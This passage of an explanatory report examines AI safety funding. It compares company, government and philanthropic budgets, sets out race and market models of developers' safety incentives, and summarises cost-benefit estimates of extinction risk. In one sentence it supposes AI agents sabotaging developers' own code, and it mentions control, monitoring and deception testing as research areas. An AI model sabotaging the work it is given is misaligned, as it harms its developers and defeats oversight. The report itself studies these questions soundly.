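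In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team had never received that share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would have been a small fraction of the compute it uses now, because the promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023.

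Companies can define safety work differently, so outsiders could compare their safety budgets only if each company reported staff, salaries and compute under the same headings and said which projects it counted as safety work.

Figures for what companies give to outside researchers are easier to find. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million, by its own valuation, over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If it provides equal amounts each year, that is $50 million annually, nearly two-thirds of the AI Security Institute's budget. However, Nvidia is donating its own product, which can't be used to pay salaries. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, has committed $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023, but announced no new recipients in the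 first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding it down. Several developers have also contributed to the British-led Alignment Project.

These gifts are very small compared with what the same companies spend on compute. The Forum's entire fund would cover about five hours of Anthropic's compute spending at the company's rate in the first half of 2026.

### Counting people and papers

Headcounts avoid some of the accounting problems, because a researcher's work is often public even when the budget is not. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on governance and other nontechnical subjects. He estimated the number of safety staff at each organization. For large companies this requires judgment about who counts, so his total is approximate.

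It is also probably out of date. Philanthropic commitments have roughly tripled since then, and BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. These grants averaged only about $7,200, enough for a trip or a few weeks of work, so the number of grants is a poor guide to how many people have taken full-time research jobs.

Papers give a longer record. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that safety-related work made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. The Observatory defined safety broadly, and a narrower definition would give a lower share. Its figures end around the time ChatGPT appeared, before the recent growth in both safety research and the rest of the field. They also leave out research that companies don't publish.

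### Three ways to calculate the gap

The simplest comparison is between the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and government safety budgets. The midpoint of the companies' forecasts for 2026 is $730 billion. The British institute has about $78 million and the American center has $10 million, for a total of $88 million. The ratio of company spending to government spending is therefore about 8,300 to 1, or 73,000 to 1 using the American budget alone. If other governments together spent as much on similar bodies as Britain and the US do, the first ratio would halve to about 4,100 to 1.

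Adding philanthropy lowers the ratio of capital expenditure to known outside funding far more than adding governments would. With philanthropy included, known outside funding for 2026 is between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion, and capital expenditure is about 400 to 510 times as large. Almost all of the fall in the ratio comes from Coefficient Giving and the eight other philanthropic funders in the table.

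Both calculations compare unlike things. Capital expenditure covers much besides AI research, and it buys equipment that lasts for years, while a year of safety researchers' salaries pays for only a year of work. Spreading the whole $730 billion over the six years Alphabet expects its servers to last would reduce the annual figure to about $120 billion.

A fairer test of priorities would compare safety research funding with what AI developers spend on research, but data are limited. The best figure for a single developer is OpenAI's $19.2 billion in research spending for 2025. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $34 billion. If it spends the same share on research as OpenAI did (56%), its research costs about $19 billion a year. On that assumption, the two companies together spend roughly $38 billion a year on research, which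 is 21 to 27 times the known outside funding for safety.

That ratio is calculated as if everything the two developers do were capabilities research, which is certainly wrong. If 5% of their research money went to safety, $1.9 billion would count as safety funding instead. That would leave about $36 billion for other research and $3.3 billion to $3.7 billion for safety, a ratio of 10 or 11 to 1. If the share were 1%, the ratio would be between 17 and 21 to 1.

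| Comparison | AI spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital expenditure and the US center | $730 billion | $10 million | 73,000 to 1 |
| The same and both government institutes | $730 billion | $88 million | 8,300 to 1 |
| The same and all known outside safety funding | $730 billion | $1.4–1.8 billion | 400–510 to 1 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's research and outside safety funding | $38 billion | $1.4–1.8 billion | 21–27 to 1 |
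| The same, if 5% of the developers' research is safety work | $36 billion | $3.3–3.7 billion | 10–11 to 1 |

The research ratios could be wrong in either direction. They leave out Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. Including those companies' research would raise the ratios, while including their safety teams would lower them. The ratios also use OpenAI's costs for 2025, which have probably grown, and count field-building and policy work as safety research. If only half of the outside money paid for research, the ratio excluding developers' own safety work would rise to between 41 and 53 to 1. Developers and donors together seem to spend between ten and several dozen dollars on other AI research for each dollar on safety, in line with rough estimates of safety's share of published papers.

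Campaigners have often put the gap at 10,000 to 1. That ratio is hard to check without a date and a definition, because very different figures can produce it. Dividing $100 billion of private investment by the American center's $10 million gives 10,000 to 1. Dividing the forecast 2026 capital expenditure of nine large cloud companies, $957 billion, by the combined British and American budgets gives almost the same ratio.

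Whether the gap is growing depends on the definition used. The nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, which was 46,500 times the American center's budget that year. In 2026 the ratio is about 96,000 to 1, roughly double. The ratio of their spending to all known outside funding fell, from about 780 to 1 in 2025 to between 520 and 670 to 1 in 2026, because donors increased their commitments faster than the companies increased their capital expenditure. In dollars, that gap still grew by about $490 billion.

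## Do companies have enough reason to fund safety research themselves?

AI companies have good commercial reasons to pay for research that makes their products more reliable. They have much weaker reasons to pay for research on rare disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people and a rival could pull ahead while they did the research. Competition makes this problem worse in some models of these incentives but not in others, mainly because the models describe different kinds of market.

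### A worthwhile project that loses money

Suppose a safety project would cost a developer $100 million and prevent $600 million of expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). The world would gain $500 million. But if the developer bears only 10% of the harm itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business, the project would save it $60 million, so it would lose $40 million by going ahead.

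| Developer's share of the harm | Harm it avoids | Its gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | −$70 million |
| 10% | $60 million | −$40 million |
| 16.7% | $100 million | 0 |
| 25% | $150 million | +$50 million |
| 50% | $300 million | +$200 million |

A developer that cares only about profit turns the project down if the share is below one-sixth, or about 17%, even though the world gains the same $500 million in every row.

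A developer that bears 10% of the harm will still fund some safety research. It will fund projects that prevent more than $10 of harm per dollar spent and turn down those that prevent between $1 and $10, even though those are also worth doing. Its decision also depends on how much harm it expects. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in a young industry full of venture-funded startups, and a founder who thinks the expected harm is $300 million would have to bear a third of it before funding a $100 million project to prevent it.

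Spillovers reduce the developer's return on safety research. If half of the prevented harm would have come from rivals' models, and the developer bears none of that half, it saves only $30 million. Extra sales can increase the return. If the research also made the product more attractive and added $40 million in profit, a developer with a 10% share would break even.

### The race to be first

The example leaves out time, which may matter more to a developer than money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended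 rather than causing a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on its "enmity" toward the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two effects balance at a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose from a risky design, while a small cut in safety improves its chances by as much as before.

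The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by cutting safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to cut safety to stay in front if the margin is narrow.

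Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely to all be weak. When enmity is low and capability matters little, full public knowledge of every team's capability can also be safer than each team knowing only its own.

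### Testing the race model's assumptions

In this model the winner takes everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes that assumption, so that arriving early improves a developer's odds of leading the market but doesn't guarantee it. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the baseline, three developers each put half of their compute into capabilities research, get through the period in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a head start improves the odds half as strongly, they put only 8% of their compute into capabilities research, which slows the race considerably, and the risk drops to 49%, which is still dangerous.

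Gan's percentages are illustrative. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that developers would choose to spend half of their compute on capabilities research, so the comparisons between cases are more useful than the percentages themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, any of the three developers can cause one, and it wipes out all of them. Each therefore counts only a third of the danger it creates, much like the company in the first example. If the three could agree on a binding rule for capabilities research that maximized their joint payoff, it would cut the risk from 75% to 6%, even though that payoff leaves out all harm to the public. Self-interested developers would therefore prefer that they all go much more slowly, but each gains by speeding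 up alone.

Gan tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of ignoring rivals' losses. The result depends on which effect is removed first, so he averaged the results from both orders. The prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the baseline risk is 75%, and 44% when the baseline risk is 25%. So the case for blaming competition is strongest for people who already think the danger is very high.

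The two models mostly agree on how the number of rivals affects risk. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger. If it does, each developer may slow down a little as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Gan's model and Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model seem to disagree about openness. If developers in Gan's model publish every capabilities result immediately, no one can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't get the results that would let them catch up, which gives them a reason to gamble. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave things out and also reach foreign competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of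 an AI Race* (2026) warns that a contest between the US and China would divert time and resources from safety research. Unlike the 2013 model, it counts secrecy as a further harm, because secrecy makes public debate harder.

The assumption that matters most for safety budgets is that safety work always slows developers down. This is true when a developer delays a release or moves compute from training experiments to alignment research, but less true when it gives a grant to a university. In Gan's model, developers can take compute for safety from the share that serves customers, and he finds that extra safety work can encourage them to go faster. When he raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they increase capabilities research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

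For that reason Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop. One company slowing down alone wouldn't achieve much either. If a single developer slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut capabilities research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk would fall about a quarter as much as it would under a rule for all three.

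Gan's model can't show how much developers would choose to spend on safety, because he fixes that amount. Unlike real companies, which have customers to keep, the developers in his model get no value from current sales. If they were free to choose, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety research.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models assume. Pairs of participants played a racing game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

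The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the strongest pattern was that players followed their opponents. In the fullest version, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on which other factors were included. Unsafe choices in the game didn't harm outsiders, and the players weren't running companies, so the study supports the idea that rivals copy each other's risks but is little help in estimating how large the effect is in the AI industry.

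### A market where competition can help

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. This describes most AI companies' customers better than a race to build the first transformative AI does. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about canceling a booking. The agency would then face a fine or damage to its reputation, while the provider would bear no direct loss.

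The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model from the last step backward. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is:

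c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the size of the penalty for accidents. *k* is the amount of safety data the firm has, and *n* is the amount the provider has. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less relevant to any one firm's work.

For example, suppose both exponents are one-half, the provider has 10,000 training examples and a travel agency has none. The provider's data is as useful to the agency as 100 examples of its own, and accidents cost the agency a tenth of *b*. Halving that cost would take 300 examples from the agency or another 150,000 from the provider. But the provider's examples help every agency, so if all examples cost the same to collect, it is cheaper for the provider to collect them once it has more than 500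 customers.

Customer firms may invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains those sales, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the rivals lose them. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. If β is also one-half, each firm aims for about 76% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit.

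But the same five firms invest too little in safety if the measure includes consumers' gains from the market as well as profits. They would invest too much by that measure only if there were more of them or their products were more alike. Tsoy's main measure also leaves out harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. Competition has a second effect that works against safety, since each new rival lowers every firm's sales and therefore how much it saves by preventing accidents.

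The provider may invest too little in safety because its fee captures only part of what a safer model is worth to the firms. Its bargaining power determines how large that part is. If it gets half through a flat subscription, it stops investing when another dollar of safety data would still save the firms two dollars in total. With ρ at one-half, and as long as the firms are still adding data of their own, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Fees per unit of text make the problem worse because they discourage firms from using the model and leave the provider with less to gain from improving it.

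A provider with many customers may still invest a lot in safety, because each customer pays for part of the improvement. It can even invest so much that the customers add nothing themselves.

Tsoy then considers what a regulator could do, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Measure | Effect on the safety of final products | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for customer firms | Raises it if the minimum is above what firms already choose | Lower profits, and some firms may give up AI |
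| Audits that hold the provider to a minimum | Raises it or leaves it unchanged | A strict minimum may drive the provider out |
| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lower profits for everyone |
| Subsidies for safety data | Raises it if the right party gets the money | Public cost |

The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. Each firm has a target level of safety and adds only enough data to reach it, so the provider's safety work crowds out the firms'. As long as the firms are still adding data, a modest subsidy to the provider saves them money but leaves the final product exactly as safe as before. The same is true of a modest audit standard. To make products safer, the regulator would have to subsidize the firms or push the provider past the firms' target.

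In this model, moving legal responsibility from the firms to the provider does not affect safety if total responsibility stays the same, because the provider charges higher fees.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum standard can reduce safety, which none of Tsoy's does. In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They first agree on how to split the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. The developer then chooses how safe to make the system, and the specialist can make it safer. For each of them, doubling the safety improvement quadruples its cost.

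In the simplest case, every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and revenue is split evenly. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does. The developer can stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist must make up the difference and will do so as long as it doesn't lose money. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

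The loss of safety there is tiny, but a weaker rule does more damage. With a minimum of 0.38, the product would end up at 0.38, almost a quarter less safe than with no rule. The developer prefers to keep investing only if the minimum is below 0.375. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, whenever the developer and the specialist both get part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist makes the product less safe.

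Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product is twice as safe as it would be without regulation, and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised.

Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain is one important difference. Laufer and colleagues' developer settles its share of the revenue before it invests, so it keeps that share even if it invests nothing. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates afterward, so a less safe model earns it a lower fee.

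How costs rise as safety is added also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so a developer that did less would share in a worse product. The legal minimum removes that deterrent. In Tsoy's model, each extra piece of safety data costs the same, so a firm adds enough to reach its own target regardless of what the provider has done, and a minimum below that target changes nothing. Either difference would probably be enough to prevent the backfire.

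Neither model uses data from real contracts. A hospital software company that has built its product around one AI system and signed a long contract roughly resembles the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model. A travel agency that can renegotiate next month is closer to the firms in Tsoy's model.

### What customers pay for

In Tsoy's model, businesses lose money when AI makes mistakes, so they will pay more for AI that makes fewer. This commercial case for safety is strongest for reliability. Trout notes that invented facts have slowed the adoption of language models in high-stakes work, such as the core activities of financial firms. He expects competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing accidents that are frequent and noticeable to customers.

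Business customers can also push developers to make safer models by switching to a competitor. Many already have access to several developers' models through one cloud service, so a company embarrassed by its chatbot can try another. Developers also have reason to be careful because their reputations affect sales, especially if they hope to sell to banks, hospitals and governments.

But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. His cost formula assumes that accidents are common enough to follow a smooth curve, and that each additional piece of safety data makes them a little rarer. He also assumes that the penalty for accidents is small and that AI gives firms only a modest cost advantage. A disaster that has never happened doesn't appear in any firm's costs. A model that would never help anyone make a biological weapon looks the same to a travel agency as one that would do so once in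 ten million conversations, so the agency has no reason to pay more for the safer one. The victims of such a weapon would mostly be people who had never dealt with the agency or the model's developer.

Concern for their reputation also gives developers less reason to prevent disasters than everyday mistakes, because a disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which hurt the whole nuclear industry. If one developer's accident turned the public against AI, its careful competitors would lose business too. A developer that prevents such an accident therefore gets only part of the commercial benefit, for the same reason that the company in the first example avoids only 10% of the harm.

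Companies can also spend their research money on more data and compute, which have improved models' abilities fairly predictably, while research on an unfamiliar danger may find nothing. Trout suspects that even work to stop models from inventing facts loses out to scaling when progress stalls.

Some kinds of safety research are much more profitable for companies than others. Developers have good reason to pay for human-feedback training, filters against embarrassing answers and protection against common forms of misuse. They have less reason to develop a test for deception that every rival could use for free. Testing for dangerous abilities may even lose them money, since a developer that finds its new model too dangerous to release loses the sales as well as what it spent on the test. Interpretability research might help people oversee much more capable systems in five years, but it does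 little for current customers.

A developer's incentive to fund AI control research depends on whom the research protects. Developers increasingly let AI agents work on their own code and computers, and if an agent sabotaged that work, the developer would bear most of the loss. At a share of 50% or more, the project in the first table is easily profitable. A developer therefore has a strong reason to pay for monitoring that protects its own systems, but a much weaker one to study how the same agent might harm strangers after a customer deploys it.

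## How much would be worth spending?

In the best-known attempt to answer this question, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that, under most assumptions, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year. His simplest calculation supports large sums if the spending reduces the risk even slightly, but nobody has measured how much it would reduce it. His full model gives higher figures, which seem to rest on a mismatch of units. Much of the money might also go to things other than research.

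### The short calculation

American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life and derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, or what they are paid to take them. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year for an extra $1,000, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

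At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The money protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so Jones spreads the payment over 20 years, which comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Spending the same amount to remove only a tenth of the risk would be a bad purchase, because the benefit would be worth only $10,000.

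### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones uses the pandemic to show that Americans have already made sacrifices on this scale. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the US, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could make sense.

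He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The 0.3% death toll also reflects the precautions people took, so it doesn't show how much the lost output reduced the risk.

Two economists who commented on the paper doubted the parallel for other reasons. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, and that a government buying vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI disaster protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Lashkari, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the deaths and costs of Covid-19 were much better defined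 than those of AI. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, and puts current US spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP.

### The full model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. This lasts for one period, ten years in the baseline, and at the end AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses spending *x* to maximize:

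u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

*y* is income, *c* is consumption, and *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consumption. δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*. *V* is the value of life after the period, and β reduces *V* slightly because it lies in the future.

Spending lowers the risk according to this formula:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, *N* is the number of people paying, and α is the effectiveness of their spending. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones sets α indirectly, by asking what share of the removable risk (ξ) a whole year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, money can remove half of a 1% risk, and a year's GDP removes half of that half. Spending about $31 trillion would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

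| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| How fast extra consumption loses its appeal (θ) | 2 | fixed |
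| Value of next year relative to this year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The value of 180 is $10 million divided by average consumption of about $56,000 a year. Jones lowers it to account for the years before the risk arrives. A θ of 2 means that when consumption doubles, another dollar brings a quarter as much satisfaction.

The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much satisfaction as it gains:

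u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones rearranges the condition into a rule of thumb, in which *s* is the share of income spent on reducing risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. With values Jones considers cautious (0.01, 1% and 180), the right side is 1.8%, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

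### What the model recommends

The full model gives a much larger answer of 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
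| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

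More effective spending can lower the best amount, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money does most of the job.

Spending should be zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar of benefit. Jones's approximate test multiplies ξ by the number of years and by the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, spending should be zero. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Dividing either ξ or the removable share by five lowers the result to 0.6, and an initial risk of 0.1% lowers it to 0.3.

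Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%. The average is not a recommendation, because a government has to pick one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world.

Those simulations give no weight to people not yet born. When Jones counts a future generation as large as today's population, the average rises to 18.4% and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 15%. Letting the initial risk go as high as 10%, with no weight on future people, raises the average to 20.7%.

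### Ten years of costs

The baseline result conflicts with the short calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period to 1, so a year's GDP counts as 0.1. But he enters the value of remaining life as 180, its value in years of consumption. In ten-year periods it would be 18. The model therefore compares ten years of results with roughly one year of costs.

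With 18 in place of 180, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero. But at an initial risk of 5%, the best amount in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP, the same as in the original model at a risk of 0.5%. Counting one future generation at a 1% risk gives about 5% of GDP.

Large spending may still be justified, but this makes the answer depend far more on how much risk each dollar removes. Jones's curve implies that small budgets would achieve little, with the first $100 billion lowering the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points.

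### The case without the far future

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones's by estimating the cost of particular measures. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks even if future generations don't matter at all. Many advocates of preventing extinction are longtermists, who instead stress the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

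Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of global catastrophe of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, more than half of humanity, so an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

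They then list measures that the US could take for less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. They assume that the whole package would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

1. A cut of that size would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
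3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes the test even on these deliberately harsh assumptions. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With a standard value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

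They think an argument based on the far future would ask too much of a democracy. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk, and voters would reject the taxes. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total to 0.5%, but then halving the other lowers it only to 0.25%. Citizens who care about the distant future could still pay to protect it. If every American contributed $5 a year, they could fund $1.65 billion a year of refuges for survivors.

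The weak point is the assumption that the spending would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar, but they support it with judgment rather than data. It implies that each dollar is more than 20 times as effective as in Jones's baseline, though their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, or $1 billion a year. Philanthropists alone now expect to give more than that, so the chapter supports serious funding for AI safety but not the hundreds of billions that Jones suggests.

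### What a dollar has to achieve

A break-even calculation requires neither Jones's curve nor the assumed 0.1 points. The US has about 340 million people. With each life valued at $10 million, spending $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000. Jones said in an August 2025 talk that spending this much was "straightforward to justify".

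If the initial risk is 1%, the money has to remove only 0.3% of that risk, but no experiment can confirm that a research program has done so. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. In his illustrative scenario, safety research must cut the danger from the most advanced model about 57-fold. That takes at least 17 months if a developer devotes all its compute to safety research and the research is as productive as he assumes. If the research is half as productive, the reduction takes more than 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for development.

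### How large is the risk?

The share of the risk that $100 billion must remove to be worth spending depends on how large the risk is, and estimates vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered one version of the question in the 2023 survey that Jones cites, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question set no deadline and included "permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive. Jones needs the chance of death within a decade or two, so he was right to use a lower number, but the survey can't show that 1% is right.

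Lashkari lists several possible biases in the survey, including the framing of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. People with good forecasting records tend to be less worried than specialists, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the two groups' estimates differ roughly tenfold. The paper's own median estimate, from 241 language models, adds little evidence because the models learned from what people have written about the subject.

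A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked experts in May and June about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2050. The median estimate was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it, so each person's risk of death would be between 0.1% and 1% with slow progress and between 0.5% and 5% with rapid progress. To break even, spending $100 billion would have to remove about 3% of the risk if that risk is 0.1%, or 0.06% of it if it is 5%.

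Lashkari also questions whether averaging is the right response to such disagreement. Some people dislike unknown odds more than known ones and plan for the worst estimate they consider plausible. A government that planned this way would spend more than one that used the middle estimate.

### Can lives be added up?

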